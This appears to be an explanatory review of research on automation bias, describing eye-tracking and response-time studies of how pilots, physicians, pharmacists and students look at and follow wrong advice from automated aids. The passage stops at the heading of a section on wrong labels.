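# How wrong recommendations from an automated aid change where and how long people look

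## What is automation bias, and how is looking measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated aid's recommendation over other evidence, including correct evidence that contradicts it. An aid is any automated system that recommends a judgement which a person may accept or reject, such as software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram or a cockpit display that lists the steps for dealing with a failing engine. Research on automation bias started mostly with pilots and later spread to medicine, industrial control rooms and the military. Much of it measures how often people follow wrong advice. Eye-tracking studies also record where people looked before they decided, and for how long. This can help show whether people who followed wrong advice never looked at the evidence against it or looked at it and followed the advice anyway, which error counts alone can't show.

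### The engine-fire simulation

The best-known early example of automation bias comes from a flight simulator. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes how, during a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Of the pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

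The original study, *Electronic Checklists* by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), used a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center whose design Degani and Palmer had already described in *Electronic checklists* (1991). Twelve two-pilot airline crews flew the same short trips. Four crews used a paper checklist, and four used an electronic one and touched each item to acknowledge it. The last four used an electronic version that detected completed items automatically and left the rest to the crew.

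*Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes the emergency using video recordings of these flights. Just after takeoff, an engine-fire warning came on for nine seconds, with no other sign of fire. Both engines then lost performance, the right one much more than the left, and the pilots could hear a low vibration. Shutting down the left engine counted as an error because the real problem was on the right. One of the four paper-checklist crews and five of the eight electronic-checklist crews made this error. All twelve crews landed safely.

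The percentages are based on very few crews. The 25% is one crew out of four. Five crews out of eight is 62.5%, so the 75% is probably three of the four crews that used one of the two electronic versions. Segal points out that Mosier did not test the difference with rigorous statistics. A quick calculation suggests that if the type of checklist made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this wide, in this direction, about one time in four. An expert observer in the cockpit also gave the crews with the self-sensing checklist the highest marks for communication and decision making (4.3 out of 5, against 3.83 and 3.88 for the other two groups), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the automation had made them careless.

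Accounts differ on what exactly misled the crews. Segal describes a brief fire warning, a loss of power and vibration, while Jovchevski and colleagues say the checklist itself recommended the wrong shutdown. Mosier and colleagues concluded more generally that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information if it encourages them to read the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of from the aircraft's own systems. They thought the same of procedures that crews perform from memory. The crews that left both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. The study illustrates the problem well but gives a poor estimate of its size.

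### Bias, complacency, trust and reliance

A person makes a commission error by following an aid's wrong recommendation, such as shutting down the wrong engine on its advice. An omission error is a failure to act on something because the aid did not point it out. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot flying on autopilot who does not correct a drift in altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan.

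*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes a larger experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students flew a simplified simulation in which they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

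On the six events where the aid gave no prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On the six events where the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 3.92 times on average, and 23.1% followed it every time, even though the gauges that would have shown them the error were on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall because it was right on many other events. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

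Mosier and her collaborators, in a 1998 definition that Jovchevski and colleagues quote, attributed both kinds of error to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By this definition, a mistake made with an aid is automation bias only if there was other information to seek. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be biased if the instruments show a discrepancy, but is only misinformed if nothing in the cockpit contradicts the instruction. An experiment on automation bias therefore has to give participants access to evidence that the aid is wrong. In experiments with images, this evidence is usually in the image itself.

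Jovchevski and colleagues then distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people follow the aid without consulting the evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the aid anyway. This distinction draws on two explanations from the earlier literature, that people use the aid's output as a shortcut to save effort and that they overestimate the aid's ability. Under the first explanation, people would not look at the evidence, but under the second they might either skip it or look at it and discount it. Verification means comparing the aid's recommendation with the underlying evidence before deciding. Eye tracking can show whether a person looked at the evidence, which is necessary for verification, but not whether they made the comparison.

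Authors sometimes use "complacency" interchangeably with "automation bias". Complacency means that an operator watches an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants and so detects its failures late or never. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They also found that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias appears in the operator's decisions, as omission or commission errors. The two overlap, since a complacent operator will make omission errors, but automation bias can occur without competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which Lyell and Coiera found it in people with only one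 task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram.

Trust is an attitude towards the aid, while reliance is acting on what it recommends. Somebody can distrust an aid and still follow it because time is short. The students in Skitka's study underrated their aid but still followed roughly two-thirds of its wrong instructions. The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, and the students estimated about 81% or 82% for each. However, they gave these estimates at the end of the session, when some may have noticed mistakes that they had missed at the time.

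### Four ways for an aid to be wrong

Suppose a security officer screens X-ray images of luggage with an aid that draws a box around anything dangerous and names it. The aid can fail in at least four ways.

- A miss: there is a knife in the bag and the aid draws no box.
- A false alarm: the aid draws a box around something harmless, in a bag with nothing dangerous in it.
- A misplaced mark: there is a knife in the bag, and the aid draws its box somewhere else.
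- A wrong label: the aid draws its box around the right object and assigns it to the wrong class, for example by labelling a knife as a pair of scissors.

The officer needs to check different things after each kind of error. After a false alarm, the claim and the evidence about it are in the same place, so one careful look at the box may be enough. After a miss, there is no mark to check, so the only protection is to search the whole bag as if the aid were not there, and wrong advice can shorten that search as well as lengthen it. A misplaced mark combines the two problems, because the officer can reject the box and still not find the knife. With a wrong label, the aid has directed the officer to the right spot, and the officer has to judge whether the object there looks like what the label says.

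Looking longer at the marked region can therefore help in some of these cases and hurt in others. Extra time on a false alarm may help the person recognize the error, while extra time on a misplaced mark could leave less time to look at the knife.

### Error and disagreement

An aid's recommendation can disagree with a person's own judgement whether or not the recommendation is wrong. Experiments often vary whether it is wrong, but the participant experiences only the disagreement.

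The table shows the combinations for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bag contains a knife. The figures are invented and assume 100 bags, an aid that is right about 90 of them, an officer who is right about 80, and mistakes that are independent of each other.

| | Officer's own judgement agrees with the aid | Officer's own judgement disagrees with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | Both are right, and there is no conflict (72 bags) | The officer is wrong, and accepting the advice corrects the mistake (18 bags) |
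| Aid is wrong | Both are wrong, and nothing prompts a second look (2 bags) | The officer is right, and accepting the advice is a commission error (8 bags) |

The aid and the officer disagree about 26 bags, and the aid is right about 18 of them. So an officer who gives way in a disagreement is not necessarily biased; with these numbers, giving way is the better bet when there is nothing else to go on. The two bags about which both are wrong are worse than they look, too. Real mistakes are seldom independent, because an image that is hard for the software is often hard for the person, and any such overlap moves bags out of the bottom right cell and into the bottom left. (With more than two possible answers the bottom right cell gets messier, since the officer and the aid can disagree and both be wrong.)

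The table describes an officer who has already made up their mind, but many people who use an aid have not. If the box is on the screen from the first moment, the officer may never form a separate opinion for a wrong recommendation to conflict with. In the invented example, the aid is wrong about ten bags. For eight of those bags, it contradicts an officer who judged them before seeing the advice, while an officer with no prior judgement meets no contradiction, at least when the advice appears.

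Conflict can still develop later, if the officer examines the object and comes to doubt the box. Longer looking is therefore hard to interpret in experiments where the advice comes first. The person may have looked longer because they had noticed an error, or may have noticed the error because they happened to look longer. Researchers can find out who disagreed with the aid at the start by collecting a judgement before showing the advice. But they are then studying people who have already done the work themselves, and not everybody uses an aid that way.

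### From eye movements to numbers

Most modern eye trackers shine invisible infrared light at one or both eyes and film the small reflection it makes on the cornea, along with the pupil. The tracker uses the position of this reflection relative to the centre of the pupil to compute where in the scene the person is looking (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). Some systems keep the head still with a chin rest, others sit below the monitor and allow limited head movement, and others are worn like glasses.

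When people look at a picture, their eyes alternate between pauses, called fixations, and jumps, called saccades. A pause must last some minimum time to count as a fixation, and Brunyé and colleagues give just under a tenth of a second as an example. The researcher chooses that minimum, so two laboratories could count different numbers of fixations in the same recording.

The researcher also draws the areas of interest, which are the regions of the display for which looking is measured, such as the box around a suspected knife, or the knife itself where the aid has missed it. An outline that is too tight excludes fixations that land just beside the object, while one that is too loose includes fixations unrelated to it.

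In an early study summarised by Brunyé and colleagues, Kundel and Nodine examined why radiologists overlook lung nodules, which are small spots on chest X-rays that may be cancer. They called a miss a search error if the radiologist's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of visual angle of the nodule. If the radiologist had fixated there for less than 600 milliseconds, they called it a recognition error, reasoning that the nodule had not stood out from its background. If the fixation was longer, they called it a decision error, reasoning that the radiologist had picked out the nodule but misjudged it. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. The 600-millisecond cutoff is a convention, and eye trackers cannot observe the moment of recognition, so separating the last two categories requires interpretation. But in roughly 70% of the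 errors the radiologist had looked at the nodule and still got it wrong, so looking at something should not be taken as evidence of having checked it properly.

Four measures come up constantly in studies of automated aids:

- Fixation count is the number of fixations in an area of interest.
- Mean fixation duration is the average length of those fixations.
- Dwell time is the total time spent fixating the area.
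- Fixation rate is the number of fixations per second of viewing.

The first three are tied together by simple arithmetic:

dwell time = fixation count × mean fixation duration

A person can accumulate more dwell time on an object by returning to it more often, resting on it longer each time, or both. Each pattern can have several psychological meanings. According to Brunyé and colleagues, a high fixation count may reflect how much an area stands out, how informative it is, how much a person can take in per fixation, or how difficult the material is to process. Long fixations may mean difficulty or valuable information, and part of the time may be spent planning the next saccade. An officer who dwells on a box could be doubting the aid or just looking at a complicated object.

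Fixation rate behaves differently from the other three, because it divides by viewing time. In this invented example, one person views two bags, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice, and the area of interest is the marked object.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Total viewing time | 8 s | 12 s |
| Fixation count | 20 | 24 |
| Mean fixation duration | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
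| Dwell time | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |
| Fixation rate | 2.5 per second | 2.0 per second |

With the wrong advice, the person fixated on the object four more times and spent 1.2 seconds longer on it. The fixation rate still fell, because the number of fixations rose by 20% while the viewing time rose by 50%. The share of viewing time spent on the object also fell, from 75% to 60%. The rest was spent on saccades, blinks and looking at other parts of the bag.

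If one research team published the dwell times and another the fixation rates, the first would report that wrong advice draws attention to the marked object and the second that it reduces it. The reports would seem to contradict each other, though both would accurately describe the same behaviour. Dwell time better indicates how much looking the object received in total, while fixation rate better indicates how densely fixations on it filled the available time. Comparing two experiments therefore requires checking which measure each team used and how long the participants took.

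## Do people look longer when the aid disagrees with them?

Few experiments directly test whether people look longer when an aid disagrees with them. Most researchers make the advice right or wrong and compare how people look in each case, which tests disagreement only roughly. It seems obvious that people would look longer when an aid recommends something other than what they have already decided, because at least one of the two is wrong and another look may show which.

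### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive-care unit

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), intensive-care physicians treated patients in a mock ward for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. For each patient, the physician set the next hour's dose of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A badly wrong dose of either can kill. Because nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient, the researchers called an AI recommendation unsafe if it was an extreme overdose or underdose. When they tested the cases on other doctors, agreement with these labels was 93%.

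Each physician saw six patients. They read the paper chart, checked the vital-signs monitor, examined a mannequin and told a nurse (played by a researcher) which doses they wanted. A 60-inch screen near the bed then showed the AI's recommendation with four explanations of it, and the physicians could change their doses. The researchers, not a real AI, had written all the recommendations, and each physician got four safe and two unsafe ones. The same patient came with a safe recommendation for some physicians and an unsafe one for others, so differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the results.

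The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for only 19 of the 38 who took part. The areas of interest were the chart, the monitor, the mannequin and the AI screen, with a smaller area for each explanation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a companion paper by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), covers the decisions of all 38 physicians.

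Those 19 made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 they made when it was safe. Where they looked before the screen came on did not differ significantly between the two kinds of scenario, so the difference probably began with the recommendation.

These are fixation counts rather than dwell times, but the average fixation lasted at least 135 milliseconds on every surface. If fixations were about equally long in both conditions, the 258 extra ones add up to at least 35 seconds in a scenario that took 5.4 minutes on average. Some of that time may have had nothing to do with checking the advice. In one of each physician's two unsafe scenarios, the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind after the physician had said whether they would stop the AI. If the fixation counts include those conversations, they would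 overstate how much attention the unsafe advice itself attracted.

Physicians looked more at the recommendation when it was unsafe than when it was safe, but they did not fixate significantly more on the chart or the monitor. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the physicians showed no outward sign of trying to work out what was wrong with the advice. That may be too harsh, because the physicians had just examined the patient and committed to a dose, and they may not have needed the chart again to see that the recommended dose was far too high. An eye tracker would not detect a comparison made from memory.

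### Did the explanations help?

The four explanations showed how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives, how the dose would change the patient's predicted risk of dying, which five measurements had most influenced the recommendation, and which three past cases had most influenced it. Such explanations are meant to help physicians find the flaw in an unsafe recommendation by reading the reasons for it.

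Nagendran and colleagues found no clear sign that physicians looked more at the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, which was not a significant difference, and they attribute the extra looking at the screen almost entirely to the recommendation. But their calculation suggests that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference. The 25% increase also doesn't look that small compared with the 37% increase for the whole screen. If the averages are for each explanation separately, as the wording suggests, the four explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly a third.

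A bigger problem with the test is that, for any given patient, the explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. They could hardly help a physician tell a safe dose from a dangerous one, so a physician who ignored them wasn't necessarily being careless. The researchers list this as a limitation and say that varying the explanations would have needed a larger experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a good explanation would attract attention when the advice is bad.

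### What the physicians decided

After seeing each recommendation, the physicians said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. All 38 physicians answered, and they said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The abstract of the companion paper reports 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the AI. That leaves about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations that physicians would neither stop nor ask a senior colleague about.

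Unsafe advice also made the physicians less sure of themselves. They wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, in 57% after an unsafe one and in 36% after a safe one.

Physicians can stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. After unsafe advice, they changed the noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. For comparison, the initial doses of the physicians with gaze data differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.04. The physicians who changed their doses most tended to ask for help, so the actual danger to a patient would have been smaller than the average change suggests. Physicians changed fluid doses less after unsafe advice than after safe advice (40 against 80 millilitres per hour).

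Did the physicians who looked longer resist bad advice better? To find out, Nagendran and colleagues measured the influence of the AI on each dose as

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A score of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. A physician who starts at 100 millilitres per hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 scores 0.25. The researchers found no strong correlation between this score and the number of fixations, for either drug or either kind of advice. With only two unsafe scenarios for each of 19 physicians, they could easily have missed a weaker correlation. Still, these results don't support the idea that the extra looking led physicians to catch the unsafe doses. The physicians may have recognized the danger first and kept looking at the screen because of it.

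The experiment varied whether the advice was safe. It did not directly test disagreement, although it could have, because the researchers knew each physician's own dose and the AI's. They did compare fixations with the gap between the physician's final dose and the AI's, and again found no strong correlation. But physicians chose the final dose after seeing the advice and could have moved towards it, so that gap may understate how much they disagreed at first. Any greater disagreement with the unsafe advice was mostly about noradrenaline. Physicians' final noradrenaline doses were on average 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendations and only 0.04 away from the safe ones, while their fluid doses were about as far from the unsafe recommendations (155 millilitres per hour) as from the safe ones (171).

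The loss of half the gaze data also matters. Festor and colleagues saw no evidence that it biased the sample, but by their figures, 32% of the physicians with gaze data were senior, compared with 55% of all participants. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%), so they may also have inspected the advice differently.

### Looking back at the evidence

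Wrong advice can make people look at the evidence again when the evidence is right beside it. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists checked photographs of filled prescription bottles. Each screen showed a reference photograph of the correct medicine and a photograph of the pills in the bottle, and the pharmacist accepted or rejected the match. Each pharmacist did 200 checks, 100 of them with an aid, while software tracked their eyes through their own webcams.

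The aid displayed ticks and crosses for four features of the pills, such as colour and shape. Half the pharmacists also saw a chart of the aid's certainty. The aid's advice was right 79% of the time.

The median dwell time on the photograph of the filled bottle was 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. For the reference photograph, the medians were 0.54 and 0.41 seconds. Tsai and colleagues report no such increase for the aid's own panels. People therefore spent the extra time looking at the evidence, the opposite of what happened in intensive care.

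Differences in procedure could explain this. The pharmacists saw the advice and the photographs at the same time and had not yet made up their minds, while the physicians had finished their assessment before they saw any advice. Looking back was also much easier for the pharmacists, who only had to move their eyes across a screen, than for the physicians, whose evidence was spread around a room.

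But the pharmacists may have looked longer because the pictures were harder. The aid was a real image-recognition model with an accuracy of about 98%, and the researchers included extra cases that it had got wrong. A photograph that the model got wrong could easily be blurry or show the pills from a bad angle, and people would then need longer to judge it with or without advice. The trials without the aid can't rule this out because they used different medicines. The researchers also treated thousands of trials from 30 people as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

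The extra looking did not always protect the pharmacists from error. According to Tsai and colleagues, wrong advice reduced accuracy among those who saw only the ticks and crosses. The certainty chart gave some protection when the aid wrongly approved a misfilled bottle. Pharmacists with the chart looked longer at the filled bottle overall (a median of 0.92 seconds, against 0.80 without it), but they generally decided faster.

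As in the intensive-care study, nobody recorded whether a pharmacist initially disagreed with the aid. The pharmacist study compared right advice with wrong advice, and the pharmacists formed their opinions with the advice already on the screen.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

If people look at the evidence longer with wrong advice than with right advice, wrong advice may be making them look longer than they would with no advice. Or both kinds of advice may be shortening the time they look, with right advice shortening it more. An experiment needs comparable trials without advice to tell these explanations apart.

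*Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment with text. The 54 participants, mostly women and mostly aged 18 to 24, each judged 12 factual claims as true or false after reading some supporting evidence for each one. The claims came from StrategyQA, a public set of questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Four claims came with no advice, four with correct AI advice and four with incorrect AI advice. The researchers wrote both correct and incorrect advice for every claim and matched the two for length and format, which largely avoids the problem with the pharmacists' pictures.

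After each claim, participants rated their confidence and how much mental effort the task had taken ("cognitive load"), each from 1 to 7.

| | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Participants found the task harder when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct. They also made more fixations and saccades on the claim and its evidence, made more saccades within the advice, and took longer to move on to the panel where they entered their ratings. Confidence and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of advice.

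However, participants made more and longer fixations on the evidence when they had no advice than when they had any, even incorrect advice. Compared with no advice, incorrect advice also went with significantly higher confidence, but the differences in load and accuracy were not significant.

In this experiment, wrong advice made people look longer only in comparison with correct advice. Compared with no advice, wrong advice seems to have let people do less of their own reading, though correct advice reduced it more. The comparison with no advice matters to anyone deciding whether to introduce an aid, because the alternative in practice is usually working without one.

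Pupil size differed in a similar way with and without advice. Without advice, pupils were larger when people looked at the evidence and the rating panel, which Sun and colleagues interpret as greater effort. That is plausible, but pupils also react to brightness, and an extra panel of text could change the display's brightness. Sun and colleagues base their account of how incorrect advice differed from correct advice on fixations and saccades, not on pupil size.

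Oddly, the advice barely changed participants' answers. There were only two possible answers, so 77% accuracy with correct advice means that participants ended up agreeing with it 77% of the time, and 82% accuracy with incorrect advice means that they agreed with it only 18% of the time. If they had answered as they did without advice, those figures would have been 78% and 22%. The advice did raise their confidence by more than half a point, even when it was wrong.

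This means there was little automation bias for the eye tracker to record. Participants' answers to a separate question after each piece of advice showed that they generally noticed whether it was correct. The longer looking therefore describes mostly people who noticed the error and rejected the advice. It provides little evidence about people who accepted wrong advice, the main concern of research on automation bias. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct but did not ask for a judgement before it appeared, so again it is unclear who disagreed from the outset and who came to disagree after reading the evidence.

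### Predicting effort and confidence from eye movements

Sun and colleagues also trained seven kinds of machine-learning model to predict from a participant's eye movements whether their decision was correct, and whether they would report high or low load and high or low confidence. They always tested a model on a participant it had not been trained on. This makes the test fair, since a model can otherwise learn the habits of particular people.

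Six of their seven models were right about 79% of the time, which is not convincing evidence for their conclusion that eye movements predict correct decisions fairly reliably. The participants were right on about 79% of the claims, so a model that did not use the eye movements and always predicted "correct" would score the same.

The AUC is a more useful figure. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct decision higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The models, trained on all the advice conditions together, had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.62, so eye movements predicted poorly whether somebody had got the answer right.

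Load and confidence were somewhat more predictable, to a degree that depended on the advice. When the researchers trained models on each condition separately, six of the seven predicted load best without advice, less well with incorrect advice and worst with correct advice. Their AUCs were 0.62 to 0.68, 0.57 to 0.63 and 0.52 to 0.60, respectively. The seventh was close to guessing in every condition. These gaps are modest, and each model had at most four claims per participant to learn from. But they suggest that a measure of effort developed on ordinary reading may not work unchanged for people reading with an aid.

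Looking at the advice was among the strongest predictors of a correct decision when the advice was correct, but looking at the claim and evidence ranked higher when the advice was wrong.

Adding a questionnaire about participants' background, knowledge of AI and general trust in technology improved predictions of load and confidence. One model's accuracy in predicting load rose from 64% to 73%. Perhaps two people with the same eye movements use a seven-point scale differently.

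Sun and colleagues recommend that future models take the advice condition into account, including whether the advice is correct. This is possible in a laboratory, where the researchers wrote the advice and know which of it is wrong. The requirement makes little sense in ordinary use, because an aid that could detect its own wrong advice could withhold it.

### When the aid agrees with a mistake

To isolate the effect of disagreement, an experiment would have to keep the advice equally wrong and vary only whether it contradicts the person. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) came close in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, but they measured response times instead of eye movements.

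Thirty-five students did 60 mental-rotation puzzles. In each, they saw a picture of a three-dimensional object and had 15 seconds to pick the same object, seen from another angle, out of five pictures. They rated their confidence, and then the aid named the object in the picture they had picked. Naming the original object suggested that they had picked correctly, and naming any other object suggested a mistake. The students then had ten seconds to click "I was right" or "I was wrong". They got feedback and rated their trust in the aid.

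The setup resembles a pharmacy where a scanner checks each bottle a pharmacist fills. Suppose the pharmacist has put in the wrong pills and the scanner misidentifies them. If the scanner identifies them as a third medicine, it raises an alarm, which is useful even though the identification is wrong. If it identifies them as the prescribed medicine, it approves the bottle. The pharmacist and the scanner are both wrong in each case, but they disagree only in the first.

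| Both the student and the aid were wrong | The aid contradicted the student | The aid confirmed the student's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to final answer | 4.8 s | 3.3 s |
| Correct final answers | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Change in trust | −0.8 | −7.0 |
| Confidence in first answer (0–100) | 42.6 | 52.0 |

The students took about 1.5 seconds longer when the aid contradicted them, and they were far more likely to realize they had been wrong. The aid was wrong in both columns, so its error alone can't explain the extra time, and disagreement is the more likely cause. When the aid confirmed a mistake, as with two of the bags in the luggage example, the students took less time and usually stuck with their answer.

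The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could not control which answers students got wrong, and four students never had a mistake confirmed. The aid named the original object regardless of the student's answer in only 10% of the puzzles, about six per student, so the right-hand column is based on few trials. Students were also somewhat more confident when the aid went on to confirm their mistakes. That difference was not quite significant, but it could partly explain their speed. The extra time before clicking a button could have been spent looking at the pictures or hesitating.

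Trust fell most after the false confirmations, but this could not have helped the students on the same puzzle, because they rated their trust only after seeing the correct answer. (The size of the effect is a little uncertain. Kim and colleagues give the difference between the two situations as 8.98 points, while the averages in their table differ by 6.2.)

Their paper gives response times only for these two combinations. The other three are a right answer that the aid confirmed, a right answer that it contradicted, and a wrong answer that it corrected. According to the abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, contradicting a right answer caused the second-largest fall in trust. In most combinations, bad advice reduced trust by more than good advice raised it, and trust fell more when the final answer was wrong.

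The timing of a contradiction also affects trust. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI sometimes rejected a correctly filled prescription. Pharmacists lost more trust in the AI when this error contradicted an approval they had already given than when the AI's verdict was on the screen from the start. We can't infer from this that they also looked at the pills for longer, because people can lose trust in an aid without checking its advice more closely.

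## Does a wrong label draw attention to the object it names?

When an aid finds the right object but gives it the wrong label, people can see the evidence against the label. They might pay more attention to the object as soon as something seems off, even before they can explain what is wrong. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) tested this idea in two experiments at Paderborn University in Germany, reported in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*. They were looking for a sign of "healthy distrust", a careful attitude towards AI that stops short of rejecting it outright. Because vague suspicions are hard to put into words, they measured attention instead of relying on what people reported, using a method that does not involve eye movements.

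### Attention and eye position

People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so they usually look at whatever they are paying attention to. According to *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*, they move their eyes about three times a second. But attention can shift while the eyes stay still, for example when a driver looking at the road ahead notices a cyclist at the edge of their view. Psychologists call this covert attention, and call attention that moves with the eyes overt attention. Hermann von Helmholtz was probably the first to study covert attention systematically, in the nineteenth century. He stared at a pinhole of light in a dark room and found that he could attend to a place away from it.

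Heyman, Montemayor and Grisanzio (2017), in *Dissociating Attention and Eye Movements in a Quantitative Analysis of Attention Allocation*, tracked people's eyes while briefly showing them two small stimuli, one above the other. When the two were close together, people could answer correctly about either one from the same eye positions. Yet on any single trial they answered correctly about only one, so eye position alone can't explain which one they got right.

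*The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* explains that eye trackers record overt attention directly, but researchers can only infer covert attention from eye movements. A luggage screener could notice a mislabelled knife without looking directly at it, or look at the knife while thinking about something else.

### A race for short-term memory

Peters and colleagues based their measure on the Theory of Visual Attention, which the psychologist Claus Bundesen published in 1990. In this theory, all the objects in view race for a place in visual short-term memory, which usually holds only three or four, and a person recognizes an object when it gets a place. Each object has a processing speed, v, and objects processed faster are more likely to get in first.

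Two quantities determine these speeds. C is the person's total processing capacity, the sum of the speeds of all the objects. Its unit is the hertz, so a capacity of 100 Hz means that the person could process 100 objects per second, although they couldn't hold that many in memory at once. The other quantity, w, is the share of the capacity that one object gets. With only two objects, which researchers call the probe and the reference, the speeds are

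v_p = C·w

v_r = C·(1 − w)

If w is 0.6, the probe gets 60% of the capacity and the reference gets 40%. An object's share depends on how clearly its features stand out and how much they matter for the task. *Benefiting from binary negations?* (Banh, Tünnermann and colleagues, 2024) describes how the theory calculates this share. The strength of the visual evidence for each feature is multiplied by the feature's importance, and the sum of the results is compared with the sums for the other objects.

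Peters and colleagues expected a wrongly labelled object to get more than half of the capacity (C) when it was next to a correctly labelled one. They also expected wrong labels to change C itself, but didn't predict the direction. Distrust could raise C by making people more alert, or the conflict between label and object could use up some of it.

### Judging which shape flickered first

To measure C and w, the researchers showed participants two shapes side by side. Each shape flickered briefly, and participants said which one had flickered first. The flickers were 0, 16.7, 50 or 100 milliseconds apart. A shape that gets more attention is more likely to be processed first, so people may report that it flickered first even when it didn't. Greater overall accuracy means a higher C, and a tendency to choose the probe means a higher w.

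If the probe flickers first by time t, the probability that the participant says so is

P(probe first) = 1 − e^(−v_p t) + e^(−v_p t) × v_p/(v_p + v_r)

The first part, 1 − e^(−v_p t), is the probability that the probe's flicker reaches memory before the reference flickers. Otherwise, with probability e^(−v_p t), the two flickers race to reach memory, and the probe wins with probability v_p/(v_p + v_r), which equals w.

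If the reference flickers first, the probe can be registered first only if the reference has not been registered by the time the probe flickers, so P(probe first) = e^(−v_r t) × w. When the shapes flicker together, t is zero and both formulas reduce to w. Someone who divides attention equally will then choose each shape half the time.

The table shows the formula worked out for a head start of 20 milliseconds (0.02 seconds) and equal shares of attention. The two capacities are the averages that Peters and colleagues found, one with correct labels and one with wrong labels.

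| | C = 112 Hz | C = 106 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the probe, v_p | 56 per second | 53 per second |
| Probe gets in during its head start | 0.674 | 0.654 |
| Probe misses its head start but wins the race | 0.163 | 0.173 |
| P(probe first) | 0.837 | 0.827 |

At this delay, losing 6 Hz of capacity leads to one more mistake in every 100 judgements.

### Easy and hard shapes

The first experiment tested, without AI labels, whether people pay more attention to shapes that are harder to classify. The 32 students learned to sort abstract line drawings into Type A and Type B. They could sort the blue drawings by whether a curved line bent inwards or outwards. They had to sort the red ones by whether they were wider than they were high, which was difficult when width and height were nearly equal. After a quarter of the flicker judgements, they also had to classify both shapes, with two seconds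 to respond.

Peters and colleagues expected the harder shapes to draw more attention, but when a red shape appeared with a blue one, the harder red shape got only 45% of the capacity. Total capacity was about the same whichever shapes appeared. The researchers conclude that easier shapes draw more attention, and suggest that the time limit may have encouraged people to concentrate on the shape they could classify quickly.

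Colour may be a better explanation than difficulty. When both shapes were red and one was harder, the harder one got 51% of the attention, which is indistinguishable from an equal share. Yet the students' accuracy differed more between easy and hard red shapes (68% and 57% correct) than between blue and red shapes overall (69% and 63%). If difficulty determined the shares, the two red shapes should have received unequal attention too. Blue also contrasted more strongly with the grey background than red did. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that contrast explains the whole effect, because the lines were thin and the difference in contrast was small. In the second experiment, easier shapes again got slightly more attention, but that analysis combined differences in colour with differences in proportions, so it can't separate the effect of colour from that of difficulty.

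### What wrong labels did

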